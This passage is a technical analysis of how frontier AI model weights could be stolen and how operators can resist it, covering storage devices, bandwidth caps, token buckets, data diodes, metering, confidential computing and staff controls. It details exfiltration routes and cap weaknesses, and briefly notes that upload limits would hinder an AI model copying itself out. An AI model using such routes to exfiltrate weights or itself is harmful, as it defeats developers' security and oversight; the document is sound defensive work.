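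This traffic also makes theft harder to notice inside the data centre. When a link carries the equivalent of a full model at every training step, one more copy adds very little to the total volume. Guo and Tomlinson list the speed at which data can leave as one reason insiders are such a serious threat.

### How much of the model one accelerator holds

Device memory is very fast but limited in size. A Rubin GPU holds 288 GB, so a large model has to be split into shards, one per GPU. A thief who compromises a single GPU may get only one shard.

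The table shows the fewest Rubin GPUs that could hold the running example. The last row is for a thief who wants to train the model further and so needs to hold the 14 TB checkpoint plus 2 TB of gradients.

| Use | Memory needed | Rubin GPUs needed | Share on each GPU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Running it at 16 bits | 2 TB | 7 | 14% |
| Running it at 8 bits | 1 TB | 4 | 25% |
| Running it at 4 bits | 0.5 TB | 2 | 50% |
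| Training it further | 16 TB | 56 | 2% |

Seven GPUs would have only 16 GB left after loading the 16-bit weights, and the model also needs memory for the intermediate results it stores for each conversation, so eight GPUs are more realistic in practice. An operator could also spread the model across all 72 GPUs in the rack, with just 28 GB of the 16-bit weights on each.

How useful a shard is depends on how the operator splits the model. A few complete layers are useless on their own, but shards that each hold some of the experts from every layer might together form a damaged, partly working model. The number formats from the previous section weaken the protection from splitting the model, since moving from 16 bits to 4 raises the largest share of the model on one GPU from a seventh to a half.

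A thief might also combine shards from different copies of the model. Suppose every copy has the same n shards and the thief compromises GPUs at random. The average number of GPUs needed for a full set is

n × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)

which is 3 GPUs for two shards, 18 for seven and about 350 for 72. NVIDIA estimates that a 100-megawatt data centre could run 40,000 Rubin GPUs, so even 350 is less than 1% of a large site. An operator could make this harder by splitting or transforming each copy differently.

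These calculations assume that the thief attacks accelerators one at a time, for instance by tampering with the chips. An intruder who controls a host can reach much more memory. Each tray in the Vera Rubin rack holds four GPUs with a total of 1,152 GB of device memory, enough for two complete copies of the model at 4 bits. The tray's two CPUs together can have another 3 TB, enough for the whole model at 16 bits. NVIDIA also designed the rack so that software can treat it as one large accelerator. Sharding therefore protects against an attack on one chip, but gives little protection once the thief controls the software that manages the chips.

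### The memory a thief needs

Whoever receives the stolen weights also needs enough accelerator memory to hold them. At 4 bits per weight, the running example needs two Rubin GPUs, and a full NVIDIA rack with 20.7 TB of device memory could hold about 40 copies. AMD's Helios rack has 31 TB, according to VentureBeat, so a thief wouldn't have to depend on one manufacturer.

A thief could run the model without accelerators. A 0.5 TB copy fits in the memory of one Vera CPU, which can have 1.5 TB. If the model uses 52 billion parameters per token, stored at 4 bits each, the CPU has to read 26 GB for each token. Its memory bandwidth of 1.2 TB/s would allow up to 46 tokens per second for one user. The real figure would be lower because the CPU also has to do the calculations, but it could still be fast enough for a conversation.

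These requirements might stop an individual thief with little money, but they wouldn't stop a company or a state, which would need only a few servers to start using the model. Serving millions of users or repairing a heavily compressed copy takes far more hardware. For the running example, a full repair would need 16 TB by the calculation above, which still fits in one rack.

### Capping traffic between servers

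Bandwidth limits inside a data centre can constrain exfiltration if the operator places them around a group of inference servers. The links within the group have to be fast, but the group mostly exchanges prompts and answers with the rest of the site. A cap on traffic between the group and the rest of the site would not slow the links within it.

Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes something similar to help inspectors check, during a coordinated slowdown of AI development, that a data centre isn't secretly training a new frontier model. The design divides inference machines into "pods", each with only the memory, storage and outside bandwidth needed to serve models up to a fixed size, which would make training across many pods very slow.

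A cap that prevents training could still be far too loose to prevent theft. Suppose the cap let the pods exchange a full set of gradients for the running example only once a day. Training would be impractically slow, but a thief could take a complete 16-bit copy every day. That is an average of 185 Mb/s, faster than the 100 Mb/s link in the earlier examples.

The time needed to leak a model also depends on the number of pods. A pod that can send 1 Mb/s would need 185 days to leak 2 TB. But a site with 40,000 GPUs could contain 5,000 pods of eight GPUs each, and a thief who controlled all of them could send a different part of the model from each one. Together the pods could send 5 Gb/s and finish in 53 minutes. The operator therefore needs to limit both each pod and a link that all the pods share.

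In their SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues use hardware to cap the data flowing out of the whole weight enclave. Training, inference and research that needs direct access to the weights happen inside it, where the links can stay fast. Systems inside the enclave can reduce their output by removing the model's reasoning steps or combining results before sending them.

This arrangement restricts developers that use several sites. An enclave must fit in one facility, and the draft forbids direct network connections between enclaves. Anything too large for the outbound limit has to travel on encrypted physical media, which need their own safeguards. Guo and Tomlinson describe companies doing the opposite, with Microsoft linking data centres by dedicated fibre to train a single model across them. Thiergart and colleagues concede that training across sites may be infeasible under their rules.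 They suggest exchanging gradients once a day on physical media as a speculative option.

A cap also needs equipment that can enforce it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* warns that accelerator networks have no points where an operator could inspect traffic or enforce rules. A cap is therefore more practical at the edge of the enclave, where all traffic passes through a few ordinary network links, than between individual accelerators.

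Data can cross the edge by more than one route, however. Guo and Tomlinson point out that servers contain small management processors with their own network, which work independently of the main operating system. They also warn that attackers can take over a network card's firmware, the built-in software that runs it. An attacker who did this could defeat a cap that relies on the card's settings, and a cap on the main network would miss traffic on the management network. These risks are a good reason to use hardware limits, as the draft does, provided that the operator applies them to every cable.

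### Keeping the weights encrypted

With confidential computing, a thief who intercepts the weights gets only encrypted data, though the weights can still leave quickly. Ordinary encryption protects data only in storage and in transit. Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll (2026), in *Hardware-Enabled Security*, describe confidential computing as encryption that also covers data while a processor is working on it in memory. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* applies the idea to AI services, where it can protect users' data, the model's weights and architecture, or both.

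For SL5, Thiergart and colleagues want the weights to arrive at the accelerator encrypted. The accelerator would first prove its identity and show that it started with authorised firmware, a process called attestation. It would then block the host from reading its memory and decrypt the weights there. It would encrypt any results before letting the host read them. Links between accelerators would also be encrypted.

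If this works, a thief can't use anything taken from the host memory, network or storage in the first table without the key. But the key is small enough to pass through almost any outbound limit, and stealing it along with the encrypted weights takes about as long as stealing unencrypted weights. The draft therefore requires a separate key store in the accelerator that the host can't read.

Thiergart and colleagues identify three gaps in current chips:

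- On NVIDIA's Blackwell, the generation before Rubin, the accelerator can't isolate its memory or verify its code without help from a protected area of the CPU. An attacker who breaks into that area may be able to defeat the accelerator's protection too.
- Manufacturers don't claim to stop physical attacks, though the weights have to exist unencrypted somewhere during computation. The draft calls for tamper protection around both the computing cores and the accelerator's memory.
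- No current chip prevents composition attacks, in which an attacker combines permitted operations so that together they leak the weights. Checking each operation separately doesn't help, because none of them is forbidden.

The draft mentions two possible defences against composition attacks. One is Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that removes the CPU from the trusted components and has the accelerator's firmware check that operations run in an approved order. The other is to allow only large, fixed programs already checked for leaks. Developers could do this without waiting for new chips, but it would make their software more complicated. Neither is an established solution for frontier models, and the draft does not settle whether such checks are practical for training or for research into how models work.

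Rubin may close part of the first gap. NVIDIA says it extends confidential computing to a whole rack, including the Vera CPUs. This seems to enlarge the trusted area but keep the CPU inside it, whereas Thiergart and colleagues want an accelerator that can protect itself from a hostile CPU.

The effect of encryption on performance is uncertain. NVIDIA says that Vera supports confidential computing "while preserving performance" and that its network cards encrypt traffic at close to normal speed, but it has an interest in saying so. Thiergart and colleagues give no estimate. The table of speeds suggests that the difficulty lies with NVLink. BlueField-4 can encrypt 800 Gb/s, which matches its network speed, but encrypting NVLink at full speed would require each GPU to handle 12,000 Gb/s in each direction, fifteen times as much. Even a 5% slowdown in a data centre with 40,000 GPUs would waste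 the equivalent of 2,000 of them.

Developers would also need confidential computing on all the hardware they use. Jang notes in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that Anthropic runs its models on Amazon's and Google's chips as well as NVIDIA's, and that Google's TPUs did not yet support the technology. A thief can choose which copy to steal, so encrypting the weights on NVIDIA hardware does little good if the same weights are readable on another machine.

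## Storage capacity and carrying weights out by hand

A cap on data leaving the network does not stop someone from copying the weights onto a drive and walking out with it. The size of the weights prevents this only if the storage needed to hold them is too big to carry.

### How much a drive holds

Tom's Hardware's *Massive 8TB SD cards are set to ship 'shortly'* (2026) lists a price of $569.99 for a 2 TB microSD card, which is the size of a fingernail and fits in a phone. The running example would just about fill that card at 16 bits and take up a quarter of it at 4 bits. The 1.56 TB of published files for Kimi K3 would also fit.

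Twenty years ago, a thief would have needed many microSD cards to carry a large model's weights. The record capacity for a card was 400 GB in 2017, up from 8 GB a decade earlier (Meyer, 2017, *SanDisk's New Memory Card Lets Phones Store a Record 400GB of Data*). Two manufacturers announced 1 TB cards in 2019 (Price, 2019, *1TB microSD Cards Are Coming to a Store Near You*). The 4 TB card described in PetaPixel's *SanDisk is the First to Cram 4TB into a microSD* (2024) is late. Samples were almost ready to ship at the time of the Computex 2026 trade show, according to Digital Camera World's *World's first 8TB SD and 4TB microSD cards are coming soon!* (2026).

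| Year | Largest microSD card | Cards needed for 2 TB | Cards needed for 0.5 TB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About 2007 | 8 GB | 250 | 63 |
| 2017 | 400 GB | 5 | 2 |
| 2019 | 1 TB | 2 | 1 |
| 2026 | 2 TB | 1 | 1 |

Growth in card capacity has slowed, from a factor of 50 in the decade before 2017 to a factor of 5 in the nine years since. The slowdown does little to help defenders, because a 2 TB card can already hold 4 trillion parameters at 4 bits each, more than any of the open models listed earlier has.

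The largest data-centre drives hold about 245 TB. Kioxia (2025) announced one in a 2.5-inch case, about the size of an old laptop drive. Bollengier (2026), in *Micron 6600 ION 245TB is now shipping*, confirmed that Micron's was on sale by April 2026. One drive can hold more than 120 copies of the running example at 16 bits, or about 490 at 4 bits.

### How long writing takes

These devices differ in write speed, the rate at which a drive can store new data, much more than one would expect from their price or size. The table uses manufacturers' top speeds, so real transfers would often take longer.

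| Device | Capacity | Top write speed | Time to write 2 TB | Time to write 0.5 TB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Announced microSD and SD cards | 4 and 8 TB | 104 MB/s | 5.3 hours | 80 minutes |
| SD card now on sale | 2 TB | 150 MB/s | 3.7 hours | 56 minutes |
| Hard drive | 30 TB | 275 MB/s | 2 hours | 30 minutes |
| Data-centre solid-state drive | 245 TB | 3,000 MB/s | 11 minutes | 2.8 minutes |
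| CFexpress card for film cameras | 4 TB | 3,500 MB/s | 10 minutes | 2.4 minutes |
| Portable solid-state drive | 8 TB | 3,800 MB/s | 9 minutes | 2.2 minutes |

The first row may be optimistic, because the rating on the announced cards guarantees only 10 MB/s of sustained writing, according to Tom's Hardware. At that speed, writing 2 TB would take more than two days. The cards also need new readers, which no device has yet. The 150 MB/s in the second row comes from TechRadar, and reaching it requires the manufacturer's own reader. The hard drive's speed is one eighth of the 2,200 MB/s that Kioxia gives for eight such drives together.

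Small cards may get faster. Sandisk (2026) already sells the CFexpress card in the table, and Digital Camera World's *SanDisk announces its fastest-ever portable SSD (and boy is it fast!)* expected the portable drive in shops in the second half of 2026. TechRadar's *SDUC cards in multi-terabyte capacities are already shipping* describes SD Express, a newer SD card interface that can carry roughly 1 to 4 GB/s. If a card's memory could keep up with it, writing 2 TB would take 8 to 33 minutes.

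### The bandwidth of a carried drive

A carried drive has an effective bandwidth, which makes it possible to compare it with a cable:

R = C / (t_write + t_carry + t_read)

where C is the amount of data on the drive and the three times are for writing it, carrying it and reading it at the other end. For a full drive, C is the drive's capacity.

HotHardware lists Micron's 245 TB drive at 3,000 MB/s for writing and 13,000 MB/s for reading. At those speeds, copying the 2 TB model onto the drive takes 11 minutes and reading it back takes less than 3. If the journey takes two hours, the whole theft takes about 2.2 hours, an average transfer rate of 2 Gb/s.

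| Route for 2 TB | Total time | Effective bandwidth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 Gb/s link, all of it | 27 minutes | 10 Gb/s |
| Data-centre drive, two-hour journey | 2.2 hours | 2 Gb/s |
| Card at 104 MB/s, two-hour journey | 13 hours | 350 Mb/s |
| Same card, writing at 10 MB/s | 63 hours | 71 Mb/s |
| 100 Mb/s link, 1% of it | 185 days | 1 Mb/s |

An open 10 Gb/s connection is faster than the drive, so a thief with access to one would have little reason to visit the building. Once the operator caps the network, even the slowest card is about 70 times faster than the thief's share of the connection. A tighter cap makes carrying the weights out more attractive, so the operator has to strengthen physical security along with the network cap.

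Extra capacity barely changes these results. If someone filled the 245 TB drive, writing would take 23 hours, reading would take 5, and the effective bandwidth would be 18 Gb/s. A drive with half the capacity and the same speeds would manage 17 Gb/s. With the journey time fixed, the bandwidth of ever larger drives approaches

R = 1 / (1/w + 1/r)

where w is the write speed and r is the read speed. For Micron's drive, that is 19.5 Gb/s. The links inside the data centre can supply data at 100 GB/s, so the drive itself is the slowest part of the copying.

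Guards need to watch for the copying of weights onto a drive, because the thief or an accomplice needs access to the machine while it happens. Most of the journey, and the later reading of the drive, take place where the thief is safe. A thief who removes a drive that already holds the weights doesn't need to spend time copying them.

### What can stop a drive from leaving

A network limit doesn't restrict data carried out on a drive. RAND's SL5 limit covers carried drives too, but guards can't measure the data on a memory card they haven't found. The defender has to stop the thief from copying the data to a device, leaving with it or reading it afterwards.

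An operator can prevent weights from being written to external drives by locking down the ports. Disabling the ports in software is weak protection, since an intruder who controls the server may be able to re-enable them. Removing or physically blocking them is more reliable, though servers still need bays for their own drives. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues also bans wireless devices from the rooms that hold protected systems, which keeps out phones and the memory cards inside them.

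A thief cannot read a stolen encrypted drive without the key. A US defence configuration rule on STIG Viewer (2026) requires organisations to encrypt data on portable media when they decide that the risk warrants it. RAND's list of controls for model weights combines encryption with restricting access to authorised staff. The restriction matters because a running server has already unlocked its drives, so a thief who can give it commands can have it read the weights and write an unencrypted copy elsewhere.

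Failed drives need the same care as working ones, because a drive too unreliable for daily use may still hold readable data. In the upload-limit proposal published by Redwood Research, Greenblatt suggests that nothing except people should leave the data centre. A broken drive would then stay inside until someone destroyed it, and the operator could no longer return faulty parts to suppliers. If the drive was encrypted, destroying its key gives some protection in the meantime. Staff also need an accurate count of the drives to notice when one is missing.

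Greenblatt proposes using metal detectors and X-rays to search everyone on the way out. He concedes that this could miss storage devices that contain no metal, but thinks that forcing attackers to use more exotic devices would still help. A fingernail-sized card is hard for any search to find, so relying on exit searches alone seems unwise.

If staff must work in pairs, a thief needs at least one accomplice. Thiergart and colleagues require two authorised people to be present in the protected area at all times, with interlocking doors at every entrance and exit and a continuous escort for anyone without the highest clearance. Greenblatt proposes groups of five who watch one another. If one employee in a hundred would help a thief, and their willingness were independent, both members of a random pair would be willing in only one pair in 10,000. In practice, the protection is weaker because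 a recruiter can target friends or colleagues who share a grievance. Rotating the pairs makes such collusion harder to arrange, and the US standard behind the SL5 draft suggests doing this for two-person approvals.

The draft's facility rules call for guards to respond to an alarm within 5 minutes where protected material is accessible outside locked containers, and within 15 minutes where it is locked away. At 3,000 MB/s, a drive can store 0.9 TB in 5 minutes, which is enough for the 4-bit copy but not the 16-bit one, and 2.7 TB in 15 minutes, which is enough for both. The guards may therefore arrive after the copying has finished, so they have to keep the intruder from leaving.

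### When forcing a physical attack is a gain

Greenblatt accepts that upload limits leave physical theft possible, but says that "forcing physical attacks seems like a big win". He is probably right about remote attackers. A hacker abroad can try many companies at little personal risk, while physical theft requires someone to enter a particular building, where guards can catch them. Upload limits would also hinder an AI model that tried to copy itself out, which Greenblatt also wants to prevent, because the model would need human help to move a drive.

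The size of the gain depends on how many people go in and out. Greenblatt expects that maintenance visits might be rare enough to keep searches affordable. But the largest AI data centres have hardware failures every day. An operator might have to let broken machines accumulate and repair them in batches, which would reduce the number of visits but leave less computing power available.

The risk of theft also depends on how many sites hold a copy of the weights. If, for illustration, a thief had a 1% chance of success at each site in a given year, and the sites were independent, the chance of at least one theft across 50 sites would be 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. Strong guards at the headquarters therefore matter less when the weights also run at dozens of other sites.

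Against a leading state, the advantage shrinks further. The SL5 draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of a thousand experts, a budget of up to $1 billion, and access built up over decades. Such an attacker can recruit staff or place an agent among them. Greenblatt himself lists smuggling by personnel, drilling through the walls, and a device hidden during construction as remaining dangers. His argument is strongest for a single, well-guarded site that the developer controls.

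### Staff at cloud and data-centre providers

Many developers don't control the buildings where their models run. Anthropic offers its Claude models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so copies of the weights appear to be stored in many data centres that other companies own and staff.

In late 2025, this arrangement led to a public dispute about Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out its safety commitments. In the policy, Anthropic promised strong protection against most attackers, including corporate espionage teams, for weights covered by its ASL-3 security standard. In May 2025, it had amended a footnote to exclude "sophisticated insiders" from the standard, defined as insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights.

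A critic argued that a cloud provider's employees are not Anthropic's insiders, so the promise in Anthropic's policy had to cover them. With a senior executive's approval, a provider's team would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines, and the critic thought a competent team could extract the weights without much difficulty. The critic concluded that Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy. Searches and paired work did little to reassure the critic, since the provider runs them, and the critic doubted that Anthropic could independently check the cameras or entry logs.

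People speaking for Anthropic rejected this, saying that the ASL-3 protections also applied in cloud environments and that theft with executive backing was outside the policy's scope. One of them took "sophisticated insiders" to mean people with authorised access to the weights, including those at partner companies. This person believed that Anthropic was well protected against partner employees who could reach the machines but weren't authorised to access the weights. The critic replied that the concern was entirely about physical access, regardless of what the provider had authorised, and that the policy referred to access to systems rather than to weights.

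One defence of the cloud providers was that Amazon's Nitro System is designed so that no employee, however senior, can read customers' data. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the system and found no gaps that would undermine that claim. The critic replied that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of defeating such protections.

Nitro is good evidence that a technician can't simply walk up to a server and copy the weights, but weaker evidence that a customer is protected from a provider that uses its own engineers and building to attack them. The SL5 draft gives the critic some support by noting that makers of commercial AI chips exclude physical attacks from the threats their security features are meant to stop.

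Whether a provider would try is harder to judge. The critic saw about a 6% chance that Amazon, Google or Microsoft would consider such a theft worth the risk within a year. Another participant thought the idea absurd, because discovery could send executives to prison and the company would lose far more than it could gain. Both views are guesses. A new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* replaced the disputed one in February 2026, but a developer that rents its machines still has to trust the provider or find some way to check on it.

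### Drives that have to leave

Some drives have to leave even a very secure site. Greenblatt allows for one such trip, when a developer moves finished weights from the training site to the site that serves users. These trips could be routine under the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, which requires encrypted physical media for any transfer between weight enclaves that exceeds the outbound limit.

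The guards then have to tell an approved drive from a stolen one, and the approved drive may contain a full copy of the model. That copy's safety in transit depends on the encryption key. The draft asks for two people, at least one of them a custodian with the highest clearance, to approve operations on the weights or the keys that protect them. It suggests enforcing this by splitting the secret so that neither person can use it alone.

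Delivering drives by hand is too slow for training across several sites. A data-centre drive can store the 2 TB of gradients from one training step in 11 minutes, but 100,000 steps at one delivery a day would take 274 years. The draft's speculative alternative, a daily exchange during reinforcement learning, would need only 90 deliveries in a 90-day run. It would work only if each site could train usefully for a day without data from the others.

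Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether a network link could safely replace these deliveries. For less sensitive traffic between secure facilities, they allow encrypted connections that use at least two encryption devices in series, each from a different supplier, so that one flawed product doesn't expose the data. They are unsure whether even this would stop a state from reading traffic between enclaves, and they call for security analysis and for training methods that could work with physical deliveries.

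## Network links and limits on outbound data

A thief who copies weights over a network doesn't have to enter the building. The slowest link on the way out limits the speed of the copying, and data centres normally buy fast links. The table gives transfer times for the running example at 16 and 4 bits per parameter, assuming the thief can use the whole link.

| Link speed | Data it can carry in a day | Time for 2 TB | Time for 0.5 TB |
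| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 400 Gb/s | 4,320 TB | 40 seconds | 10 seconds |
| 10 Gb/s | 108 TB | 27 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 1 Gb/s | 10.8 TB | 4.4 hours | 67 minutes |
| 100 Mb/s | 1.08 TB | 44 hours | 11 hours |
| 1 Mb/s | 10.8 GB | 185 days | 46 days |

The fastest link in the table is half as fast as one port on NVIDIA's Spectrum-6 switch, and many households can buy the 1 Gb/s link. Real transfers take slightly longer because addresses and error checks use a few percent of the capacity. Even so, a 100 Mb/s office line could send out the 4-bit copy overnight.

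An ordinary link therefore gives no protection. The operator has to make the connection far slower than the equipment allows, and can work out how slow by rearranging the formula for transfer time:

R = S / (T × f)

The next table applies this to copies of three sizes, again with f = 1. The 144 GB copy stores 1.15 bits per parameter, a level of compression that researchers have demonstrated on only one small model.

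| Time the theft should take | Cap for 2 TB | Cap for 0.5 TB | Cap for 144 GB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 day | 185 Mb/s | 46 Mb/s | 13 Mb/s |
| 30 days | 6.2 Mb/s | 1.5 Mb/s | 440 kb/s |
| 1 year | 510 kb/s | 130 kb/s | 37 kb/s |
| 2 years | 250 kb/s | 63 kb/s | 18 kb/s |

To make the 4-bit copy take two years, the site would have to limit its total outbound data rate to about the speed of a late-1990s dial-up modem. A cap 730 times higher would still delay the thief for a day.

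### Rate caps, bursts and total budgets

Operators can cap the rate at which data leaves or the total amount that may ever leave. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* gives the example of a single wire that carries at most 100 GB a day out of a GPU. Even someone with full control of the GPU can't exceed that limit, so the weights in the running example would take 20 days to send at 16 bits per weight and 5 days at 4 bits.

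*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing language model output, makes the same point in terms of total data sent. If only 10 GB leaves a data centre, no attack can steal more than 10 GB, even by a method the defender has never thought of, as long as the data has no other way out.

A limit on the rate of outbound data only delays a thief who is willing to wait. In two years, a 100 Mb/s link can carry 788 TB, or 394 copies of the model at 16 bits. A limit on the total data sent prevents the theft, however long the thief waits, if it is smaller than a usable copy. Greenblatt's proposal for Redwood Research is a limit of this kind.

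Once a service has used up its outbound data budget, the operator has to shut it down or grant more. If the operator grants more, a thief who already has 60% of the weights needs only another 40%. The operator can safely restart the count only after replacing the model with one so different that any pieces already stolen are useless. A new version trained further from the same weights might not be different enough.

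Traffic also varies from second to second, and a cap that applied to every second separately would delay answers at busy times. Network engineers often use a rule called a token bucket to allow short bursts. (A token here is permission to send some data and has nothing to do with the tokens that language models read.) The bucket gains permissions at a steady rate r until it reaches a maximum B. Sending data uses them up, and when the bucket is empty, data has to wait. The most that can leave in a period of length t is

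D = B + r × t

so a copy of size S takes at least (S − B) / r to leave.

Suppose r is 1 Mb/s and B is 10 GB. After 22 hours without outbound traffic, the bucket is full, and the site can send 10 GB in 8 seconds over a 10 Gb/s link. This burst reduces the time a thief needs to copy 2 TB only from 185 days to 184.

A much larger bucket would defeat the cap. If the operator let unused permissions build up for 30 days, B would be 324 GB. A thief could then send the 144 GB copy in two minutes instead of the 13 days it would take at a steady 1 Mb/s. The operator therefore has to keep B well below the size of the smallest copy that might be useful.

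Quotas that reset at a fixed time have a similar weakness. With a quota of 100 GB a day and a 10 Gb/s link, a thief could send 100 GB just before midnight and another 100 GB just after. The two transfers would take less than three minutes and total more than the 144 GB copy. A token bucket that holds 100 GB and refills at 100 GB a day would allow the first transfer, but the thief would then have to wait a day to send another 100 GB.

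An operator can also set separate allowances for different kinds of traffic. Karvonen, who proposes filtering outgoing text for signs of stolen weights, calculates that exfiltrating a 2 TB model through an unfiltered allowance of 1 GB a day would take 2,000 days, though he adds that compression could shorten this. At that rate, the 4-bit copy would take 500 days and the 144 GB copy 144 days, so even a small unfiltered allowance should have its own total limit.

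### Software and hardware enforcement

A server's limit on its own outbound traffic offers little protection, because an intruder who controls the server can remove it. A limit enforced by a separate firewall or router is harder to remove. But administrators usually configure these devices remotely, so an intruder with an administrator's password may be able to raise the limit.

Hardware enforcement avoids this problem because there is no setting to change. The simplest design is a link whose transmitter can't exceed the cap, whatever software runs at either end. Another is a device at the boundary, with no remote controls, that counts and delays outgoing data. To raise the cap, someone would have to go to the building and replace or open the device.

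Such a device only has to count the data, which supports Greenblatt's claim in the Redwood Research post that upload limits are "relatively simple to enforce". It doesn't have to distinguish stolen weights from real answers, as a filter would, with occasional mistakes.

The limiter can still be faulty, and a state might tamper with it before delivery. An operator could guard against this by placing two limiters from different suppliers in series. The lower cap then applies, so if one device stops limiting the flow, the other still does. Thiergart and colleagues already require two suppliers for the encryption devices that connect secure facilities, and the same reasoning applies to limiters.

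A limiter that breaks can either fail open, which lets data flow without a cap, or fail closed, which takes the service offline. Failing closed is safer for the weights, but it requires spare equipment that also enforces the cap. Thiergart and colleagues list backup arrangements for encryption devices that fail closed as an open question in their draft.

### One-way links

A data diode is a link that can carry data in only one direction. In a typical optical design, one end has a transmitter, the other has a receiver, and no fibre runs back. Software can't reverse the flow because the link has no hardware for sending data the other way.

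The direction of a data diode determines what it protects. An inward-facing diode lets training data and software updates enter the site while nothing leaves through that link. An outward-facing diode lets results or logs leave and blocks commands from outsiders, which helps protect against sabotage. But it doesn't limit how fast the weights can leave, and a fast one could transmit the whole model in seconds.

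A service that answers questions has to receive and send data, so a diode can't be its only connection. The operator could receive prompts and other data through a fast inward diode and send answers through a separate outbound link with a strict cap.

This arrangement would also solve a problem with ordinary connections, where the receiving computer keeps sending short acknowledgements that data has arrived. These can total roughly 2% of the volume received, so downloading 10 TB of training data would send out 200 GB, more than the 144 GB copy. If the operator capped outbound traffic at 1 Mb/s, the acknowledgements alone would limit downloads to about 50 Mb/s, and the 10 TB would take 18 days to arrive.

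Transfers through a data diode work without acknowledgements, so the sender can't tell whether any data was lost. It has to add redundant data that the receiver can use to reconstruct lost pieces, or send everything more than once. This is inconvenient for large downloads and impractical for tasks that need quick exchanges between two computers.

The US security standard behind the draft by Thiergart and colleagues mentions hardware that enforces one-way flows as a possible way to control information. The draft requires incoming data to stay in a physically separate staging area until it has passed checks for malicious content. A diode that only lets data in would fit between that area and the protected network, though the draft doesn't specifically require one.

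### Independent metering

A separate meter can show whether a limiter on outbound data works. The meter is most useful if it reads traffic directly from the cable, comes from a different supplier and sends its readings to staff who don't run the servers. It should count every bit that crosses the network boundary, including addresses and acknowledgements, because counting only the model's answers would miss the other data leaving the network.

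Staff can then compare the meter's total with the outbound total in the service's own records. The comparison has to be precise, because on a 100 Mb/s link, an alarm that ignores differences below 1% could miss a steady leak of 1 Mb/s, which would exfiltrate the 4-bit copy in 46 days.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends a "one-in-one-out" policy, under which every message leaving an inference server must respond to an incoming one. A thief would then need someone outside to keep sending requests, which the operator could trace to customer accounts. The policy doesn't limit the length of responses, so the paper also recommends quotas and fixed formats. If no response could exceed 16 KB, exfiltrating 2 TB would take at least 125 million responses.

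Monitoring also helps on networks that are supposed to have no outside connection. RAND reports that many classified US networks automatically test whether they can reach the internet. One expert told RAND that unintended connections on such networks happened about 300 times a year.

Those accidents could matter a great deal if the network had no cap. If each one lasted a minute and a thief could use all of them at 1 Gb/s, each would let out 7.5 GB, and the total over a year would be 2.25 TB, more than the full 16-bit model. With a 1 Mb/s cap, the yearly total would be only 2.25 GB. An operator who disconnects a network therefore still has a good reason to cap the traffic leaving the part that holds the weights.

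Even without an accidental connection, isolated computers can slowly leak data through sound, radio waves and other emissions. At an illustrative 1 kb/s, leaking the 2 TB would take more than 500 years. RAND says many experts think stealing full weights this way is infeasible, though an encryption key is small enough to leak.

### Every exit and every copy

If a site has several exits, a thief can use all of them at once. The transfer time becomes

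T = S / (R₁f₁ + R₂f₂ + … + Rₙfₙ)

where each R is the speed of one exit and each f is the share of it that the thief can use. The fastest exit matters most, even if few people regard it as an exit. The table adds some plausible links to a site one at a time, with f = 1 throughout.

| Link added | Its speed | Time for 2 TB over all links so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers to customers | 1 Mb/s | 185 days |
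| Server management | 10 Mb/s | 17 days |
| Logs sent to a security team elsewhere | 100 Mb/s | 40 hours |
| Off-site backups | 10 Gb/s | 26 minutes |

The cap on customer answers is almost irrelevant by the last row. An operator might overlook the other three links because none of them serves customers.

Guo and Tomlinson describe several routes out of an AI data centre in their draft for NIST. Besides the gateway for users' requests, there are data transfer nodes, which move large datasets between the site and outside storage as fast as possible. Administrators use the separate management network to install firmware and collect readings such as temperature and power use. Security teams log users' requests and the model's responses, and sending complete logs off site could roughly double the amount of text that leaves.

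If the gateway already has a rate limit, it usually caps the number of requests each customer can make, to protect the service from overload and keep customers within their plans. An intruder who controls the inference servers could send data by another route, so this cap is a poor guide to how quickly weights could leave.

Backups are especially hard to fit under a cap. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue of safety measures for general-purpose AI, proposes hardware limits on all of a site's data channels, loose enough for regular backups but tight enough that defenders would notice a theft before it finished. These aims can conflict, because a weekly backup of the 2 TB model needs 26 Mb/s, and a thief could use the same link to take the 4-bit copy in 42 hours. Keeping backups inside the boundary or moving them on encrypted drives under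 guard would be safer.

Software updates are mostly inbound traffic, so a data diode that only lets data in could handle them. If the operator uses an ordinary two-way connection instead, its outbound traffic has to count towards the site's outbound total.

Brown and colleagues suggest also limiting transfers between systems within the site. This could help if the servers that hold the weights send only text, while other servers add images, audio or video before replying to users. The cap on data leaving the site has to allow for those large files, but the cap on data leaving the weight servers could be much lower.

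The operator also has to add up the caps of all the sites that hold a copy. If ten sites can each send 1 Mb/s, a thief who controls one of them needs 185 days to extract the 2 TB model, but only 18.5 days if they control all ten. Dividing a fixed amount of traffic among more sites lowers the cap each one needs, which slows theft from any single site but gives the thief more sites to attack.

Copies outside the capped sites are a bigger problem. RAND warns about backups that are less protected than the main copy, training files that nobody deleted, and temporary copies that researchers forgot to remove. It also describes a 2023 accident in which Microsoft exposed 38 TB of confidential data through a cloud access token that gave more permission than intended. That is as much data as 19 copies of the running example.

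### Limits in practice and in draft standards

According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company introduced more than 100 new security controls when it released Claude Opus 4, including "preliminary egress bandwidth controls," which limit outbound data to protect model weights. Many of the other controls followed established practice, but Anthropic regarded the bandwidth controls as more unusual and experimental.

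To impose the limits on outbound data, Anthropic had to find out how data was leaving its internal systems, and it says this improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks. It also sees the limits as preparation in case it eventually has to keep weights on networks with no outside connection.

Anthropic planned to lower the limits over time, which implies that in May 2025 a thief might still have finished stealing the weights before being caught. Anthropic didn't give the limits in the announcement or the longer report, so an outsider can't calculate how long a theft would have taken. It also excluded nation-state attackers from the scope of its ASL-3 protections.

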